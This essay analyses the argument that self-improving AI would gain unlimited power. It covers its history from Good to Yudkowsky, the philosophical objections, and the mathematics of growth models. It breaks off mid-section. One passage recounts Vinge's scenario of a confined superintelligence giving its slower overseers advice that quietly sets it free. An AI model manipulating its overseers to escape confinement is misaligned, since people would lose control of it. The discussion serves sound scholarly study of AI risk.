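# Would self-improving AI have unlimited power? The singularity argument about speed, intelligence and destruction

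## The argument and its steps

The singularity argument is about what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) became able to improve AI. According to the argument, such a system would soon think so fast and so well that, compared with humans, it would have effectively unlimited time and resources. A more modest conclusion, in some ways more worrying, is that the system could cause a catastrophe well before it got that far.

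Statisticians, novelists and AI theorists supplied the parts of the argument over about fifty years, and they rarely stated all of it at once. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. An AI that can do AI research helps to build a better AI, which is also better at AI research, so progress speeds up.
2. The loop keeps running until it has produced systems far beyond human ability.
3. Machines run much faster than brains, so such a system fits years of thought into a few human days.
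4. Intelligence can stand in for what the system lacks at the start, whether that is money, equipment, data or time.
5. Destroying is easier than building, so even a limited advantage is enough to do enormous damage.

Researchers call the feedback loop in step 1 *recursive self-improvement*. The loop might lead to an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing the research, but it can also exist without one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where AI only multiplies the speed of research by some factor, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. *Superintelligence* means an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

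### Where the steps came from

In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser (2012). He meant machines that learn. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea behind step 1, that machines can do the work of designing machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would occur. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination.

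Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) put the reasoning in terms of cost. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In a note, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which compares progress with the historical record and does not imply that it is infinite.

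Step 2 is in the same chapter, with little support. Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but called it "odds on" that it doesn't. He acknowledged that very large brains might become unmanageable, as large businesses can, but he thought other explanations of the limits on human intelligence more acceptable. An editor's note at the end of the chapter added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, a reservation critics have repeated ever since. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

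In a widely quoted passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

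Much of this conclusion is already in the definition. If people built the first such machine, and it is better than people at building machines, then it can presumably improve on itself at least once. It doesn't follow that the next improvement will be as large or come sooner, and Good gives no argument for either in this passage. Good's abstract also opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so the paper is not simply a warning. He called the machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later quotations leave out.

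Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the missing claim about timing. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that minds greater than ours would make progress much more rapid. He saw no reason why this progress would not include still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tests solutions in the world over generations, while people test them in their heads and can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such mental trials at far higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge called this event "the Singularity", by which he meant a point where our models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

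Step 3 is also in Vinge's essay, as a reply to people who hoped to keep a superintelligence locked up. He argued that a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would surely, over a few years of the prisoner's own time, come up with helpful advice that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge considered speed alone the lesser advantage, though. He called it "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better mind as well as a faster one, and he admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like.

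The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded this contrast into three types of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter, which is roughly Vinge's strong superhumanity. Good also anticipated the collective form in his 1962 chapter. He expected machines to link up and act as one, which would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members can only talk to each other.

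The usual figure for speed is a factor of a million. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report Bostrom's argument that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. The arithmetic gives about 2,700 years. Step 3 requires far less, since a speed-up of a thousand turns three days into eight years. The million comes from Good, who used it in 1962 to compare an electronic component with a neuron. He concluded that he might have overestimated the cost of the machine, because fast parts can do the work of many slow ones. In 1965 he repeated the ratio and concluded that the machine would still need an enormous number of parts working in parallel. The figure describes how fast a switch can flip, while the speed of a whole mind made of switches also depends on how many switching operations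 each thought takes.

Step 4 owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) answered the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money. He wrote that people who say this talk "as if guns had grown on trees", when humans began with poor claws and teeth and got their weapons and wealth by thinking. He also argued that the range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. If so, the human level would be an odd place for step 2 to stop. The comparison with other species is good evidence that intelligence can eventually produce resources, but weaker evidence about how soon, since it took a great many of our ancestors many thousands of years.

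Yudkowsky comes close to step 5 in the same chapter. He thought that a given level of offensive technology tends to require less sophistication than the technology that defends against it, and he pointed out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. He was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, so anyone who applies the remark to AI needs a further reason to think the same imbalance holds there.

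### Three senses of "unlimited"

The word "unlimited" in the conclusion can mean at least three things. In the *literal* sense, the AI's capability becomes infinite. In the *practical* sense, it stays finite but grows so large that no human limit matters. In the *sufficient* sense, it is just large enough to defeat or destroy human society.

People have occasionally meant the literal sense. In 1996 Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list that computer power "goes to infinity" four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence, by which he meant AI researchers as good as human ones. His starting point was Moore's law, the historical pattern in which computing power doubled about every two years. Suppose the researchers behind that pattern are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so two years of their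 own time pass in one calendar year, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Yudkowsky's argument, an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Replying to the same message in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that each doubling would keep taking two years of the researchers' own time. The second objection seems more damaging, because the sum comes to four years only if every doubling is as easy as the last and requires only thought, and not, for example, a new factory. Yudkowsky has since described everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", and says that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law.

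Hardly anyone defends the literal sense now. Ord, whose paper is about equations in which capability goes to infinity at a finite date, is not sure whether anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers who use such equations typically expect them to stop matching reality before that date. Everitt and colleagues likewise tell readers to take "singularity" loosely. Current claims are about finite changes that would still affect the world a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, describes how AI that can replace human researchers would compress decades of progress into years or months. Thirty years of progress in three years would be a tenfold acceleration, and in three months it would be 120-fold.

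Chess shows why it matters which sense of "unlimited" is meant. New versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, regularly beat older ones, so the older ones did not play perfectly and their ability was not literally unlimited. But the world champion has no realistic chance against even last year's version, so its ability is still unlimited in the practical sense. If the program were handicapped until the champion usually won, it would lose that practical sense too, but an ordinary club player would still lose to it. Step 5 is, in effect, about whether human society is more like the champion or the club player.

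The three senses are nested, because infinite capability would be practically unlimited, and practically unlimited capability would be enough to defeat human society. A successful argument against the sufficient sense would therefore rule out the other two as well. An argument against the literal sense, such as a proof that no machine can compute infinitely fast, refutes a claim that almost nobody makes and does not affect the other two.

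### How people build and improve AI today

Good and Vinge wrote before anyone knew what advanced AI would look like. The leading systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of adjustable numbers. Computers, rather than programmers, set these numbers during a *training run*. They show the network enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In a later stage, the network attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the computers strengthen whatever led to success. A large run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a file called the *model*, and a company can run a great many copies of it at once. An *agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, that works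 through a long task step by step with little supervision. *Compute* means the chips and running time needed for training, experiments and everyday use.

Researchers improve these systems with more chips, better data or better methods, called algorithms. To find a better algorithm, someone has an idea, writes the code, tests it in small training runs and, if it works, uses it in the next large one. AI already helps with parts of this. Ord's examples include AI that found better procedures for adjusting a network's numbers, AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the arithmetic that takes up most of a network's running time), and AI that writes code for new systems and runs experiments on them.

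In the current picture of self-improvement, AI systems help produce a successor, whereas in an older one a program rewrites its own code on the spot. Each full round now takes as long as the experiments and the training run. A model that works twice as fast may still have to wait for chips that are no faster. But some improvements, such as better tools or a more efficient way to run the same model, can help immediately without a new training run.

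### What kind of evidence bears on each step

Some steps can fail while others hold. If the self-improvement loop fades out after making AI moderately better than people, step 2 is wrong, and AI's power very probably isn't "unlimited" in the practical sense. But if step 5 is right, the AI may still be dangerous. A case against the whole argument therefore has to address the last step as well as the early ones.

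For the accelerating loop (step 1), philosophers can work out which assumptions Good needed and whether they are coherent, but not how fast anything will happen. Mathematical models reduce the question of speed to a few quantities, chiefly whether AI's help with research grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Researchers then have to measure those quantities, either from the historical record of how much effort past improvements took or inside the AI companies, where the early rounds of the loop are already under way. The same measurements help estimate how far the loop runs (step 2). So do results from physics and computer science, which set outer limits on what any machine can do. These limits rule out literally unlimited power, but it is harder to tell whether any of them is close enough to human ability to matter.

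The value of machine speed (step 3) depends on how research projects spend their time. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast thought only doubles its pace. The evidence on whether intelligence can replace resources (step 4) comes mostly from history, in particular how often the cleverer side came out ahead with less money or fewer soldiers, and how long that took. There are also theoretical results on how much anyone can infer from limited data. The claim that destroying is easier than building (step 5) can be checked against the record of attack and defence in software, disease and war, especially the resources attackers needed to succeed compared with those defenders needed to stop them or to recover.

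## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good went in a single sentence from a machine that can design better machines to an "unquestionable" explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the steps in between, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is wrong. He uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

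1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning no disasters, shortages of resources, lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason an explosion wouldn't happen is that people, or the machines, don't want one.

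Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do so faster. The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who asks the question lives on one where it did. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers accepted that this objection raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

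Premise 2 requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning, which produced today's leading systems, is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or give it more data.

### The proportionality thesis

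Premise 3 is the explosion itself, the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its builder by an amount δ. If AI₁ can design an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, the sequence eventually reaches AI++. Each step depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

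Suppose a designer that is 10% more intelligent can design systems that are 10% more intelligent. Each generation is then 1.1 times as intelligent as the last, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% increase might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it started.

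The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't need a single thing called intelligence. It works for any capacity, such as programming ability, if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. But then only programming ability is sure to explode. Chalmers leaves open whether skill at science, persuasion or war would rise with it.

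The argument also does not specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers derives "soon after" from an additional assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

### Do shrinking gains run out?

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument requires each increase to be at least a fixed minimum, δ, so McDermott would have to show that the increases really do shrink. This reply is logically correct, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers agreed that this thesis may largely determine whether his argument succeeds.

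Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI but no runaway growth, gave the objection a number. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argued that a system could improve itself an infinite number of times and still stay within a bound. If each generation improves by half as much as the one before, he wrote, intelligence never gets beyond double. Starting from 1, with a first gain of ½:

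1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The cap of double depends on the size of the first gain. When each gain is half the previous one, the ceiling is the starting level plus twice the first gain, which can be very high. If the first improvement added fifty times the starting level, the ceiling would be 101 times that level.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered with a different series, in which the gains also shrink every time:

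1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … = ∞

The sum of this series, the harmonic series, has no upper limit. The terms ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total eventually passes any number. It passes Walsh's limit of 2 at the third improvement.

Growth is very slow after that. Reaching ten times the starting level takes more than 12,000 improvements, and reaching a hundred times takes about 10⁴³, which at one improvement per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. A process can therefore have no upper limit and still never become unlimited in practice.

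The exchange shows that an AI could keep improving forever without its intelligence becoming unlimited, and that diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a ceiling. Evidence is needed to determine which series, if either, describes AI, because the answer depends on how large the first gains are, how fast they shrink and how long each round takes. Yampolskiy adds that returns might not diminish at all, since a system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, but he gives no evidence for this.

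### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers supports his thesis mainly with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Chalmers also expects a 10% increase in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%.

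The philosopher David Thorstad finds this far too little in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That point would mark a break in human history, and our fate would then depend on the machines. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the predicted growth.

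Thorstad argues that the Turing example is a local observation. It comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and growth at one point doesn't establish growth over many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. If we consider only design ability, it isn't obvious that Turing's was just slightly above average, or that his machines could design anything.

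I find the second half of this criticism hard to answer on Chalmers's behalf.

The first half applies less fully, because the thesis only has to hold for long enough. Seven doublings produce more than a hundredfold increase, so a proponent needs evidence that improvement can continue for several rounds, but not that it can continue forever.

The form of Good's argument also fits teaching. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers that a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train still better teachers, who would train better ones again. Yet nobody expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that human brains have a fixed capacity, which may make the returns to teaching diminish, and that AI design may differ. That is plausible, but it means Good's conclusion depends on facts about AI design rather than on the form of his argument.

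Walsh makes a related point, that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. His example in 2016 was that deep learning had become better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. Ord's examples of AI helping with AI research show that this evidence is now out of date. The distinction still holds, because AI can help with research without helping in proportion to its intelligence.

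### Reasons to expect growth to slow

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting sustained growth in intelligence. The first is that it is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is why many proponents assume faster than exponential growth. Such growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026, but the actual figure in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Anyone who predicts machines thousands of times more intelligent than people therefore needs strong evidence, more than someone who predicts an advantage just large enough to be dangerous.

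Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easiest fish are caught first. He says cleverer researchers don't remove the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking. But in an intelligence explosion, each discovery would also increase the number and skill of the researchers, so the outcome depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Thorstad acknowledges that several models favourable to the hypothesis already include diminishing returns.

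Third, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If one-tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be reduced, the algorithm can run at most ten times faster, however much engineers speed up the rest. Yudkowsky (2013) argues more generally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that an intelligent system looks for ways around obstacles. It might replace the algorithm with one that doesn't need the slow part. This works for some obstacles, but a new chip factory still takes time to build.

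The fourth reason is that resources are finite and transistors can't shrink forever. Chalmers agrees that there are physical limits but sees little reason to think human brains are near them.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

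That is good evidence against expecting hardware alone to produce an intelligence explosion, but weaker evidence about better algorithms. Yudkowsky compares IBM's Deep Blue, rated around 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached about 3,200 using roughly a fifth as much arithmetic (though that count leaves out Deep Blue's custom chess chips). Equal increases in chess rating also multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, so whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale.

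### Effort and resistance

Bostrom's version of the argument, in *Superintelligence*, is about the speed of improvement:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort another unit of intelligence requires. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, notes that the equation is true by definition. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on how he expects the two quantities to change.

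He expects effort to rise, first because AI near the human level will attract money and talent, and then because the system will reach "crossover", the point where it contributes most of the effort to improve itself. The guide illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google's staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, making its search engine 10% faster to use would speed up Google's own work by only 0.05%.

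Bostrom also gives several reasons why recalcitrance may be low:

- One missing insight might be all that separates a mediocre system from an excellent one.
- A system that has learned to read well could quickly absorb everything on the internet.
- Its owners could buy far more hardware.
- If the first human-level AI is a simulated brain, programmers could start adjusting its software instead of struggling to scan tissue.

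He concludes that the step from human level to superintelligence will probably take somewhere between minutes and years, though he doesn't exclude decades.

A participant in the reading group asked why nobody would have used these supplies already. A system would presumably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and its developers would have bought the hardware as soon as it was useful. Developers have done both, well before their systems could run a research programme. Thorstad adds that humanity already has the Library of Congress and isn't superintelligent. He argues that Bostrom offers no evidence that the missing insight exists, so proposing it just restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

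Bostrom's fastest scenario needs recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, to fall as intelligence rises. He infers this from history. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each period adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so recalcitrance must have halved. If the system also adds its own growing effort, its intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

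Thorstad rejects both parts of the supposition. The doubling describes hardware, not intelligence, and the effort was far from constant, since the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This seems right, and it removes the main historical support for the fastest scenario. If recalcitrance doesn't fall, Bostrom's equation can still give exponential growth, but only if recalcitrance stays constant.

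In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), the information scientist Sebastian Benthall assumes that effort and recalcitrance (the difficulty of further improvement) both increase linearly with intelligence. The rate of improvement then approaches a constant, so intelligence grows steadily and never explodes. Benthall writes that Bostrom doesn't mention that recalcitrance might rise, but the reading-group guide reports that Bostrom expects diminishing returns on several paths, including simulated brains. In this model, intelligence still grows without limit, and it can grow quickly if the constant is large.

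### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky asks how much extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and because this number was above 1, the reaction grew. It took two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same number would have made it double every tenth of a second. So the return per round determines whether a process grows, and the length of a round largely determines how fast.

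He describes three possibilities for AI. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 because each gain in performance takes exponentially more work. A million units of work might yield a gain of 6 (the base-10 logarithm of a million), and reinvesting those 6 units would raise the gain only to 6.000003. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up a world economy that remains much larger than any one system. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short, so a single AI rewrites its software or takes over more computers without waiting for new factories.

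The historical evidence Yudkowsky collects is mixed. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. On the other hand, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take evolution ten times as long as the step before it. He concludes that no single law of growth covers all these cases, and that researchers should model what causes improvement instead of choosing a preferred growth curve.

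His best argument for a high return is a more modest version of his 1996 one. Human engineers made computers exponentially faster with brains that ran at a constant speed, so engineers running on those computers should make even faster progress. Anyone who says that rising difficulty would cancel this out has to explain why it didn't stop the human engineers. The eighteenfold increase in effort that Thorstad cites is only part of the explanation, because the chips improved by a much larger factor. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison with Intel, whose spending grew exponentially but more slowly than the power of its processors. The chip record doesn't show that faster computers lead to better ideas.

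AI progress since 2013 is evidence against the fizzle scenario, in which AI isn't worth its cost and faster chips find too few buyers to justify new factories. Companies have been building factories and data centres to meet the demand from AI. Details of the explosion scenario haven't matched events well either. Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting the structure of proteins after it had run out of quick ways to improve itself, but DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that couldn't improve itself, largely solved that problem in 2020. So far, improvement has come from many companies, large investments and long training runs, which looks more like the combustion scenario. But people did most of that work, so it is limited evidence about what happens when AI does it.

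### Data and hardware as limits

Benthall also has a more specific reason to expect high recalcitrance. He argues that getting more intelligent in any field partly means getting better at predicting what happens in it, and that a system can improve its predictions in only four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Or it can get better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. A system that only rewrites its own code will therefore soon stop improving.

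Benthall's argument is weakest in the word "soon", because a limit at perfect accuracy doesn't matter much to a system that is still far from it, and he doesn't estimate the distance. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the case he considers unpromising, in which hardware stays constant and better software alone sustains self-improvement. If that is possible, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent very rapid progress.

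Since he wrote, AI developers have bought chips and collected data on an enormous scale, which supports his view that both are important. But AI systems can also generate some of their own data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Today's models practise on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research involves a lot of programming, so this practice reduces the need for outside data in the field that matters most for self-improvement. It helps much less in medicine, where researchers still have to give people a new drug and follow them for ten years to learn its effects over that period.

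## Mathematical models: when a feedback loop runs away

Walsh and Yampolskiy argued about series of improvements, which leave out how long each improvement takes. Growth equations put time back in. Most models of an intelligence explosion are variations on one equation, where A is the capability of the AI and dA/dt is the speed at which A increases:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p is the strength of the feedback. Doubling A doubles the speed of improvement when p = 1 and quadruples it when p = 2.

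The effect of p is easiest to see in the time A takes to double. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| p | Each doubling takes | A reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | never (growth in a straight line) |
| ½ | 1.4 times as long as the last | never |
| 1 | exactly as long as the last | never (exponential growth) |
| 1.01 | 0.7% less time than the last | after about 145 years |
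| 1.1 | 7% less time than the last | after about 15 years |
| 2 | half as long as the last | after 2 years |

Below p = 1, growth is slower than exponential. Above p = 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The end of that period is a *mathematical singularity*. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised to find one at p = 2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that the date of the singularity moves further into the future as p approaches 1 and disappears only when p is exactly 1.

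An infinity of this kind doesn't discredit the equation. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which only mark where the theory stops applying. He found that economists often choose equations that can't produce such infinities, because they consider infinite knowledge impossible. He replies that a growth model can be accurate for a long time without holding forever.

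The 1960 model that predicted an infinite population in 2026 is an example, with p = 2. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the curve to two thousand years of data and gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Several researchers thought the curve fitted well, but according to Sandberg, population has departed from it since 1970.

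### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models get p from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the faster new ideas get harder to find. If L stays constant, a positive β prevents even exponential growth.

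Suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures how efficiently it uses its hardware. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives p = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore runs away if λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Papers usually report this as the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when p is. One recent estimate of r is 1.07, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

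Computer scientists had derived similar equations in a different way. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec assumed that each new piece of knowledge about building computers multiplies their speed. With a constant number of human researchers, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity.

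Moravec thought his assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. But his model still produced a singularity under the much weaker assumption that computing power increases with the square of knowledge. Growth slowed to exponential only when computing power was proportional to knowledge.

All these equations assume that whatever A measures also makes the system better at research. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of self-improving AI, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that this isn't guaranteed. A fixed method can produce a series of better agents without any of them being better at making improvements.

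### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. Other equations behave differently. Consider

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years (with natural logarithms), A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. This is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but A never reaches infinity.

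The doubling times explain why. The first four doublings take about 8.3, 4.9, 3.5 and 2.7 months. They keep getting shorter, but only about as fast as the terms of Yampolskiy's harmonic series, so their sum has no limit and A never reaches infinity in finite time. In general, a singularity occurs only when the total time needed for all the increases is finite. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in an equation of this type was enough to bring the singularity back.

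Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, thinks this non-singular growth is the realistic kind. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He derives the logarithm from networks. If a network's value to each of its n users grows with log n, its total value is proportional to n log n.

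Kurzweil also derives double-exponential growth by assuming that the resources spent on computing increase exponentially by themselves. Sandberg doesn't see why these resources should be independent of knowledge. If better technology made them grow faster, as seems likely, this second model would have a singularity.

Growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time looks like a rare exception in these equations, because small changes to the formula eliminate it. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once a model accounts for the time each improvement takes.

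### Improvement in rounds

A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, so each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. Ord compares real feedback to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps. These steps are usually too short to matter, but in AI development, where a full round includes a training run, they can last months or years.

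Suppose first that every round takes equally long. Each round adds some gain to the system's capability, A, and the gain may depend on A. This can't produce a singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Even a gain of A² per round produces only double-exponential growth, although a growth rate of A² in a differential equation would produce a singularity.

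Ord then lets the length of the rounds change. He calls the time that a round takes its *generation time*, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. His singularity theorem says that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite.
- The gains add up without limit.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds are complete by any date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A never rises by more than that sum, even after infinitely many rounds. If the times have a finite sum but the gains don't, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and by then A has passed every finite level.

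Neither condition can compensate for the other, which leads to some strange cases. Ord gives two examples, and we can add numbers to them by assuming that A starts at 1 and the first round takes one year.

In the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, or just over two years, A has 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum.

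In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. This does produce a singularity after about 100 years, but a year before then, A is only about 460. Knowing whether a curve has a singularity therefore helps us very little in predicting how capable the system would be in any particular year.

### A floor on generation time

The theorem implies that any minimum generation time, however short, rules out literally unlimited capability. A similar limit may have kept the population curve from going to infinity. Sandberg describes a revised model that keeps the same growth law but removes the infinity by including a limit on how fast people can reproduce.

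A good example for AI comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning. In Ord's simplified version, successive doublings in computer speed take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so the speed goes to infinity at year 4. Yudkowsky used the same sum in his 1996 message.

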